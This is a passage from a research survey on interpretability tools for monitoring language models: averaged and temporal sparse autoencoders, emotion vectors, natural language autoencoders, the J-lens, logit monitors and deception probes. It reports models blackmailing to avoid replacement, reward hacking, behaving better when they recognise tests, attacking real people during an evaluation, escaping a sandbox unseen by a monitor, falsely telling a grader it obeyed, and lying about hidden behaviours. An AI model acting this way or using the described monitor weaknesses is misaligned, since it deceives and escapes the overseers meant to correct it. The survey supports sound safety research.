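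Each token's activation is the average over the response plus a remainder specific to that token. The average keeps what many tokens share, such as topic, style and tone, and loses most of the detail about particular words. It also loses order, so it can't by itself show whether a response started with flattery and ended with a correction or the reverse. Averaging also weakens brief signals. A signal of strength 10 on five tokens of a 500-token response adds only 0.1 to the average.

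In one example, the model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had a feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles. Der and colleagues chose this example by hand, but they also compared the SAEs on 2,000 new turns.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to use the feature descriptions to pick the right turn out of ten. In another, it saw two lists of features and chose the one that better matched a summary of the turn. The table also gives an automatic measure of how similar the feature descriptions are to the summary. To get one list per turn from the ordinary SAE, the researchers ranked its features by either their maximum or their summed strength over the turn's tokens.

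| Features | Picked the right turn | Average share of comparisons won | Similarity to summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 0.663 |
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 0.617 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 0.647 |

The advantage looks larger in the third column because that column includes comparisons with two weaker lists from a hybrid SAE. In Der, Kamath and Thompson's summary for *Circuits Updates* (2026), the judge preferred turn-averaged features to per-token ones 77% of the time. In the full paper, the judge preferred them to features ranked by their maximum 79.7% of the time.

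The judge's preference depends on the set-up. When the researchers wrote the start of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control the format, Sonnet chose almost at random. In three other set-ups, it preferred turn-averaged features 68% to 84% of the time. The summaries probably also favoured these features. They covered 24 properties such as tone, intent and intended audience, but Sonnet was told not to quote or paraphrase the turn, so they left out much of the detail that per-token features describe best. The results are good evidence that averaging captures the general character of a turn, but the researchers didn't measure how accurately either SAE detects sycophancy.

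Shorter feature lists also make it easier to trace how earlier turns influence later ones. Across four layers, a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens has about 5,000 active turn-averaged features, compared with 128,000 per-token features. In one 14-turn conversation, the researchers traced a model's repetitive output back to a turn-averaged feature for jailbreak prompts. The ordinary SAE had no such feature. But when they tested such links in 300 conversations by changing features directly, the estimated effects matched the actual effects less closely for turn-averaged features than for per-token features.

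Der and colleagues also looked for the features that differed most between the two groups of answers in the persona vector procedure. For sycophancy, these included features for compliments, encouragement and friendly farewells, as expected. But a feature for jailbroken personas giving harmful answers was among the top ten for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. All three persona vectors may therefore partly measure compliance with an instruction to misbehave. The top feature for hallucination was described as declining to predict uncertain events, nearly the opposite of the trait. Either the description is wrong or the instructions changed something besides hallucination.

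### Continuity between tokens

Temporal SAEs keep a reading for every token but train some features to change slowly. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and use the rest for the remaining detail. If z is the list of high-level feature strengths at one token and z′ the list at the token before, training adds the penalty

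−log( exp(s(z, z′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, z′ⱼ)) ).

Here s is the cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the previous tokens of all texts in the batch, including the same text. A second term swaps the roles of the two tokens. With two texts, a similarity of 0.9 within the text and 0.1 to the other gives a penalty of 0.37. If the features were the same everywhere, both similarities would be 1 and the penalty would rise to 0.69. To keep the penalty low, the features therefore have to be stable within a text but differ between texts.

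On Gemma 2 2B, the high-level features changed about a third less between tokens than those of a comparable SAE, at the same FVE of 0.75. Probes on temporal SAE features were also better at identifying the subject of an exam question and the question a token came from. Replacing the penalty with a term that only rewarded similarity between neighbouring tokens made both worse in a smaller model.

These tests concern topic and context rather than character. A trait can also appear at scattered points in a response, where a rule about neighbouring tokens may not help. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some features kept firing after the text changed. They suggest this happens because the model itself retains earlier context, but a monitor using these features could attribute a trait to the wrong passage.

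### Emotion concepts in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used averages to study emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. The researchers averaged activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, then subtracted the mean over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of factors other than emotion.

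The vectors responded to situations as well as emotion words. When a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol instead of 1,000 mg, the reading for "terrified" rose in later layers, although only one digit had changed. This is some evidence that the vectors measure more than the style of the stories that defined them.

The vectors also affected Claude's stated preferences among 64 activities. Claude tended to prefer activities with higher readings for "blissful" (r = 0.71) and lower readings for "hostile" (r = −0.74). Across 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's reading and Claude's preferences strongly predicted how steering with that vector changed those preferences (r = 0.85).

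Sofroniew and colleagues then steered Claude in tests of misbehaviour. In the blackmail test, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In the reward-hacking test, Claude had to write code for requirements it couldn't meet honestly, and the researchers counted how often it cheated. They steered at 5% of the typical activation size for blackmail and 10% for reward hacking.

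| Behaviour | Vector | Steering away from it | Steering towards it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 66% | 0% |
| Reward hacking | Desperate | About 5% | About 70% |
| Reward hacking | Calm | About 65% | About 10% |

The blackmail rate was 22% without steering. Steering towards "desperate" could increase cheating with no sign of desperation in the text, so someone reading only the response would have missed the cause.

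Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it harsher. However, steering towards "calm" also reduced blackmail and cheating. The experiments show that these vectors influence behaviour, but not that the model has feelings.

### Is a trait in one response a lasting disposition?

A projection measures a trait in a particular response, not a disposition, which would have to persist across situations. If a model flatters the user because it was instructed to, the sycophancy reading should rise even if the model rarely flatters anyone otherwise.

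The emotion vectors were mostly local, tracking whichever emotion was relevant to the current or upcoming text. They predicted the emotions in Claude's response better when measured just before the response (r = 0.87) than at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). Much the same directions represented the emotions of whoever was speaking, including Claude.

Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe to detect emotions that a character felt but did not express. On held-out dialogues, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the scenario, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content, so the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. The model could still represent a lasting emotional state in a non-linear form, or it could recover the emotion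 from earlier tokens only when needed.

Character can also change during a conversation, so a measurement from the first turn may not describe later ones. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) took a model's average activation as the default assistant and subtracted its average while playing many different roles. They then projected the activations from each turn onto this difference. Three models stayed near their usual character during coding and practical questions, but moved away from it in emotional conversations and when asked about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the projection within its normal range reduced the harm.

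Changes after fine-tuning, measured on neutral questions, are better evidence of a disposition because nothing in the prompt encourages the trait. They still need a control, because fine-tuning can shift traits even when the data isn't meant to encourage any. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on such data, and the model's traits shifted about half as much as they typically did when it was trained on data for a different trait.

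## Evaluation awareness: describing activations in words

Neutral questions reveal a model's usual character only if the model treats them like any other conversation. If it recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, researchers learn little from its answers. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Models sometimes mention that they are being tested in their chain of thought, the text they write while working towards an answer, and researchers can count these remarks. When a model doesn't mention it, researchers have to look in its activations. Evaluation awareness can take many forms there, from suspicion that a story is staged to recognition of a particular benchmark, so Anthropic has trained models to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

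### Why an unstated belief matters

Telling a model that it is in a test can change its behaviour a great deal. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the model was told in the first sentence of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Telling the earlier Fable 5.1 the same thing lowered its rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, but it suggests that a safety test could greatly understate cheating if the model recognises the test.

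Mistaken beliefs can also be dangerous. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

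A model can also behave differently in tests without mentioning them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code more often in apparent tests than in apparent real use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until they detected no mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7.0% more often in tests, and a smaller one 65.3% more often.

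Written reasoning is becoming less informative in general. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now works more on monitoring activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

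UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published a day earlier, describes the same trend in the institute's own tests of unreleased models. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some figures. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. When researchers told Claude Mythos 5.2 to escape from a weakly protected simulated sandbox, it refused in 64% of runs. In the remaining runs, 45% of its attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its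 actions, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from the same idea as an SAE. A good description of an activation should contain enough information to rebuild it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the description is a few short paragraphs of text instead of a list of feature strengths. The NLA consists of two language models, both copies of the model under study:

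1. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector, and h takes the place of one token's embedding, the list of numbers that normally represents that token at the input.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description. It contains the layers up to the one that h came from, and a learned linear map with a shift turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h.

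Training minimises the average squared error

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is sampled from V(h).

Here V is the verbalizer, R is the reconstructor, and the average runs over activations and the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1.

Untrained copies don't work, because a language model has never received an activation from its own middle layers as input and outputs nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 is given ordinary texts cut off at random points and asked which features a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

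The two models then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with a description as the input and the true activation as the target. The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is sampled words, so it learns by reinforcement, with the reward −‖h − R(z)‖². In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation and becomes more likely to write those with above-average rewards. If three descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the average reward is −0.4, so the first two become more likely and the third less likely. Another penalty limits how far the verbalizer's word probabilities can move, which helps keep the text readable.

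The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they knew what information the activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative during training for all three. Some gains were small, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on one classification task.

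### Free text, fixed dictionaries and direct questions

An SAE can describe an activation only with the features in its dictionary, while an NLA can describe combinations of concepts that no dictionary contains. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and suggested that the model treated the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and found some.

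Activation oracles also produce text, but they answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train them on examples with known answers. One dataset uses activations from conversations where an earlier instruction determined the assistant's behavior, so the answer is known from the instruction. An oracle is convenient for measuring a chosen concept because researchers can ask the same question about every activation. It would have been less useful for the Russian answers, since nobody knew what to ask.

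The wording of the question also affects the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, simple rewordings changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. The oracles also produced made-up explanations that fit the question. Starting from a trained verbalizer worked better than starting from the unmodified model, but training the model to reproduce the text just before an activation took less compute and was often about as good.

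Both methods use a large language model as the verbalizer, so the description can include inferences that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe can do little more than read out what the activation contains, but a verbalizer given an activation about blackmail and an email assistant could infer that the scene comes from a safety test. Flexible maps in causal abstraction have a similar problem, because they can compute a variable that the network never computed.

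### Fifty tokens from each transcript

To measure evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls. They generated a description of each activation, and another language model judged whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if the judge flagged at least one description. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 97%.

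Under this rule, even rare errors add up. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of descriptions and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts without evaluation awareness. At an error rate of 3%, it would flag 78% of them. So 97% agreement is not enough to justify the rule, and the false-alarm rate on real conversations matters much more.

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested, so the researchers made three comparisons in which that belief should become stronger or weaker. The first compared tests with real use. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. If errors were independent across descriptions,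 that would imply an error rate of at most about 0.02% per description.

The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test. It flagged 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while programming, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. These figures may reflect different states, because a model could recognise a familiar format without suspecting that anyone is testing its honesty. In a version of the blackmail test from the emotion study, one description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". On SWE-bench Verified, "consistent with swebench task format" also counted as awareness.

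Sampling tokens can also miss evaluation awareness. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6's responses expressed suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. If awareness is visible at only 1% of a response's tokens, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. A larger sample might not solve the problem, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of tokens right next to a written remark about testing often didn't mention it. It would also require generating more text. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so a sample of 50 already takes 25,000.

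In the second comparison, the researchers steered the model with a vector computed as the difference between its activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations, steering towards this vector increased the awareness measured by the NLA and steering away reduced it, even on benchmarks where the model never mentioned a test. But they added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the result may partly reflect the verbalizer's ability to detect the added vector.

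For the third comparison, Claude rewrote the prompts from eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Here too, the verbalizer might have responded to exam-like text instead of the model's representation of that text as a test. The three comparisons are good evidence that the readings change in the right direction, but they don't show how much of the reading comes from that representation.

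The researchers make no stronger claim about calibration. A reading of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test, and a rule other than "any of 50 tokens" would give different percentages. The readings are most useful for comparing different evaluations, or two versions of the same one.

Two alternatives require fewer resources. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3 70B (*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*). Researchers can also ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. But the question may lead the model to combine clues it had not combined earlier, and a deceptive model could lie.

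Anthropic now reports a related measure for new models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings link evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without this information, readers can't tell how much to adjust the audit's other results.

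### Thinking about a grader

Models in training can also reason about how someone will score their work. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a task and told it not to use macros (stored sequences of commands). The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, though the model's text mentioned neither the grader nor an attempt to mislead it.

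Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a simpler case in Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula and almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did.

To test whether this information affected the answer, the researchers edited the descriptions at one token of the system prompt, changing "reward" to "penalty". The reconstructor converted the original and edited texts into two activations, whose difference Δ served as a steering vector:

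h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

α sets the strength relative to the activation's length. Averaging this vector over five descriptions and adding it at that single token made odd answers more common, and a random vector had less effect. In an earlier experiment, the researchers tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and succeeded about half the time. The edited text in that experiment contained the intended output word, so the vector may simply have promoted that word. The change from "reward" to "penalty" is harder to explain this way, because neither word is a number.

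Still, the experiment shows more about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer, because adding a "penalty" vector could change the answer even if the original description had been wrong about what the activation contained. The behaviour also changed with the size of the reward and with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

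NLAs also helped in an audit of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Without access to the training data, an auditing agent with an NLA identified the model's underlying motive in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. The choice of layer mattered, because an NLA trained on a later layer described some of the model's odd habits but not the motive.

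### Invented details and hidden codes

NLA descriptions often contain details that are false. For the rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Such errors are easy to find because researchers have the original text. To look for patterns in them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract claims from descriptions of ordinary texts and check them:

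- Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, a description might correctly give the subject but name a source that the passage doesn't mention.
- Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims.

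The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore trust broad, repeated themes more than specific statements. They based this advice on claims about the input, which they could check, and it is unknown whether it also holds for claims about what the model believes. If the descriptions tend to mention tests regardless of the input, testing could be a broad, repeated theme and still be wrong, although the low rates on real conversations are some evidence against this.

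The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which word choice or punctuation carries information that a human reader wouldn't notice. To check, the researchers rewrote descriptions without changing their meaning and measured the FVE again. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening descriptions or removing contradictions lowered it much more, but this also removes real information. Some early runs without the warm start began producing garbled text while the FVE kept rising, so readability depends on how training begins, and enough further training might still produce a code.

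### Which states can a model put into words?

A verbalizer can describe only what it has learned to express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, examines which states a model can report and what else it uses them for.

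The study introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Changing an activation slightly at layer ℓ changes the activations at the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The matrix of these effects is the Jacobian, and the J-lens averages it over token positions and a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into token scores, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging over contexts separates a general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one text. For example, a direction that raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every context gets a score of 1, while a direction that raises it by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by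 2 in the rest gets a score of 0.

Each token has its own direction. In the study, the J-space is the set of points that can be made by adding together a few of these directions with positive weights. The directions work like an SAE dictionary, except that the entries already have names. The basic version has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to express, such as "evaluation awareness", so researchers have to infer it from words such as "fake" and "fictional".

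*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at any moment and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps.

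In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently gets the information about which language to write in from outside the J-space. Similarly, a model may write differently in a test because of habits it learned in training, even if the J-space contains no sign that it has recognised the test.

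Experiments on the J-space also provide the most direct evidence that an unstated suspicion can affect behaviour. In one version of the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone, and the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written a word. When the researchers switched off these and similar patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. They conclude that its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. However, patterns for words like "fictional" and "scenario" could also affect how the model understands the story, so removing them may have changed more than its belief about being in a test.

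An NLA may describe activity outside the J-space, because it is trained to describe the whole activation, including parts the model itself couldn't report. Its FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 would be hard to explain if it could describe only a tenth of the activity, although the two figures don't measure the same thing. The remaining 20% to 40% of the variance is unexplained, and it could include a concept that matters a great deal for safety but has little effect on the reconstruction.

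### The probability of saying "The user might be testing"

The J-lens averages over many contexts to find what a model is ready to say. A simpler method measures how likely the model is to say a particular sentence in the current context. *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* (Aranguri, Goodfire, June 2026) does this with "The user might be testing", a sentence that the open model Kimi K2.5 often writes when it suspects a test. At the end of each sentence in the chain of thought, the monitor appends these words and multiplies the probabilities the model gives each token in turn. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1, the result would be 0.00012. The model would then write the sentence at that point only about once in 8,000 attempts, but the monitor computes this probability in a single run and needs no training.

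Aranguri compared the logit monitor with counting how often the model mentioned a test. Both were used to separate prompts in FORTRESS, a set of safety tests, from real conversations in the WildChat dataset. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.79 with one response per prompt, and 0.74 before the model had written anything. Counting mentions reached 0.75 with 100 responses per prompt. FORTRESS covers risks to national security and public safety, so part of the monitor's advantage could come from the subject of the prompts. A second task avoids this problem by using only FORTRESS prompts. The monitor had to predict which of them would lead the model to mention a test in at least one of 100 responses, and it had an AUROC of 0.77 before any reasoning.

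Whether a particular response mentioned a test explained only 0.4% of the variation in the readings, compared with 24.9% for whether the prompt ever led to such a remark. Evaluation awareness may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the individual response, and counting remarks in one response partly measures chance. The readings also depend on which sentence is used. The probability of "The user might be testing" correlated at 0.59 with that of "This is clearly a test", but at only 0.08 with that of "This is a fictional scenario". Anthropic's J-space experiment included "fake" and "fictional" among its words for evaluation awareness, so different methods may be measuring different suspicions under the same name.

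The logit monitor takes much less compute than an NLA and its output has an exact meaning, so it is useful for revising a test until the model no longer recognises it. But its reading depends on how likely the model is to say that it suspects a test. Training a model never to say so would lower the reading without necessarily changing what the model recognises. Aranguri expects probes and NLAs to be less sensitive to this because they read activations, but nobody has yet compared all three on a model that recognises tests and has learned not to mention them.

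## Deception: detectors without agreed test cases

A model that recognises a test without mentioning it is deceiving the testers only if it is trying to give them a false belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A measure of deception therefore has to cover both what the model believes and what it wants someone else to believe.

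Suppose a model tells a driver that a bridge is open when it is closed. If the model's map is out of date, this is an honest error. If the model is speaking as a character in a story, it is role-play. If the driver asked for an example of a false statement, the model has knowingly said something false without misleading anyone. The answer is deceptive only if the model believes the bridge is closed and wants the driver to think otherwise. The sentence is the same in all four cases, so nobody can tell from the wording alone whether it is deceptive. A model can also deceive with a true sentence, such as "the bridge was open this morning".

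### Truth probes and deception probes

To build a truth probe, researchers collect true and false statements on simple subjects, such as which country a city is in. They record the model's activation at the end of each statement and fit a logistic regression to separate the two groups. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) recounts that early truth probes failed on negated statements. Researchers train some later probes on both affirmative and negated statements. When applied to a model's own answer, a truth probe estimates whether the model represents that answer as true.

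*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train a deception probe, which is to keep the statement fixed and change the instruction. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Researchers insert the same reply after both prompts, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They drop the last five tokens so that the probe uses only activations from before the statement turns out to be true or false. A logistic regression then learns to tell which instruction the model was given. Researchers hope it detects an intention to deceive, but it can use any other difference between the two prompts.

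The best-known probe of this kind comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They trained it on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on quite different situations. In one, the model trades on inside information and hides this from its manager, and in another, it deliberately does badly on safety evaluations. They also used role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on such tests.

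The original study also reported a detection rate of at least 96% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The original study describes averaging the scores over each response and setting the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses exceed it, but the code took the top 1% of all individual tokens. With the threshold set as described, the detection rate on the role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold was therefore too low, and the true false-alarm rate was presumably above 1%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC.

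### Other models and other lies

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and got an average AUROC of only 0.689 over ten datasets. Scores ranged from 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince someone of a false identity to 0.374 on questions that pressure the model to deny facts it has learned. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the information, but the probe trained on one pair of instructions often pointed in the wrong direction. The wording of the instructions explained about 71% of the variation among 2,000 probes. Using the test results to choose the best wording for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. A single probe chosen on separate data reached 0.721.

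von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for what such probes respond to. They had models answer factual questions as characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and compared these answers with true ones from the ordinary assistant. Here the prompt alone reveals which answer is false, so they also placed both answers after the same character's prompt. Another test set truth against obedience. Asked to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model replies either "(13)", which is right but disobedient, or "[11]", which is wrong but obedient. The table shows how well five probes ranked true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B, as an AUROC.

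| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts, stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
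| True and false facts, plus wrong answers on instruction (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes mostly classify obedient answers as true. The last probe's perfect score on obedience is unsurprising because its training data included very similar cases. Its 0.976 on the characters is more impressive. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on obedience and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt.

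von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther's answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. That is a reasonable target for a monitor that should catch misinformation. But a model playing a flat-earther on request may not be trying to mislead anyone, so a probe that stays silent could be a bad truth probe and a good deception probe.

Some lies can't be identified from the text alone. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four open models, includes responses in which a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that the benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these. A probe at a middle layer generally scored the lies above the honest responses, but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's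 threshold. Llama replied exactly "I do not know the answer" 190 times, and 78 of those replies were lies. Directions built from deceptive and honest role-play separated these lies from the honest replies no better than random directions might.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore also tried to measure knowledge directly. They inserted the same denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, and used the difference of means as a direction. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The method needs no examples of lying, but it measures only whether the model knows the answer, not why it gives the denial.

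Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, compared lies that a prompt asks for with lies that come from training. Across 31 open models, detectors worked better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. They then fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as believing that the user is a woman, and to deny it. On these models, an Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that didn't carry over.

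Better probes recover some of this loss. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes that read several layers and tokens, using up to 152,980 transcripts. They tested the probes on eight fine-tuned models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. On five of the eight, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. But it worked about as well to ask the model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities of admitting and denying a lie (a median of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe).

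Some kinds of distribution shift have little effect on deception detectors. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.0 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. However, the models were small and had been told to lie, so the reason for lying was the same in every language.

### From a high AUROC to mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.98, its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and one response in 1,000 is deceptive. The average deceptive response then scores 2.9 standard deviations above the average honest one. Out of a million responses, 1,000 are deceptive, and the results depend on the threshold:

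| Honest responses flagged | Deceptive responses caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 718 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 426 | 999 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 208 | 100 | 68% |

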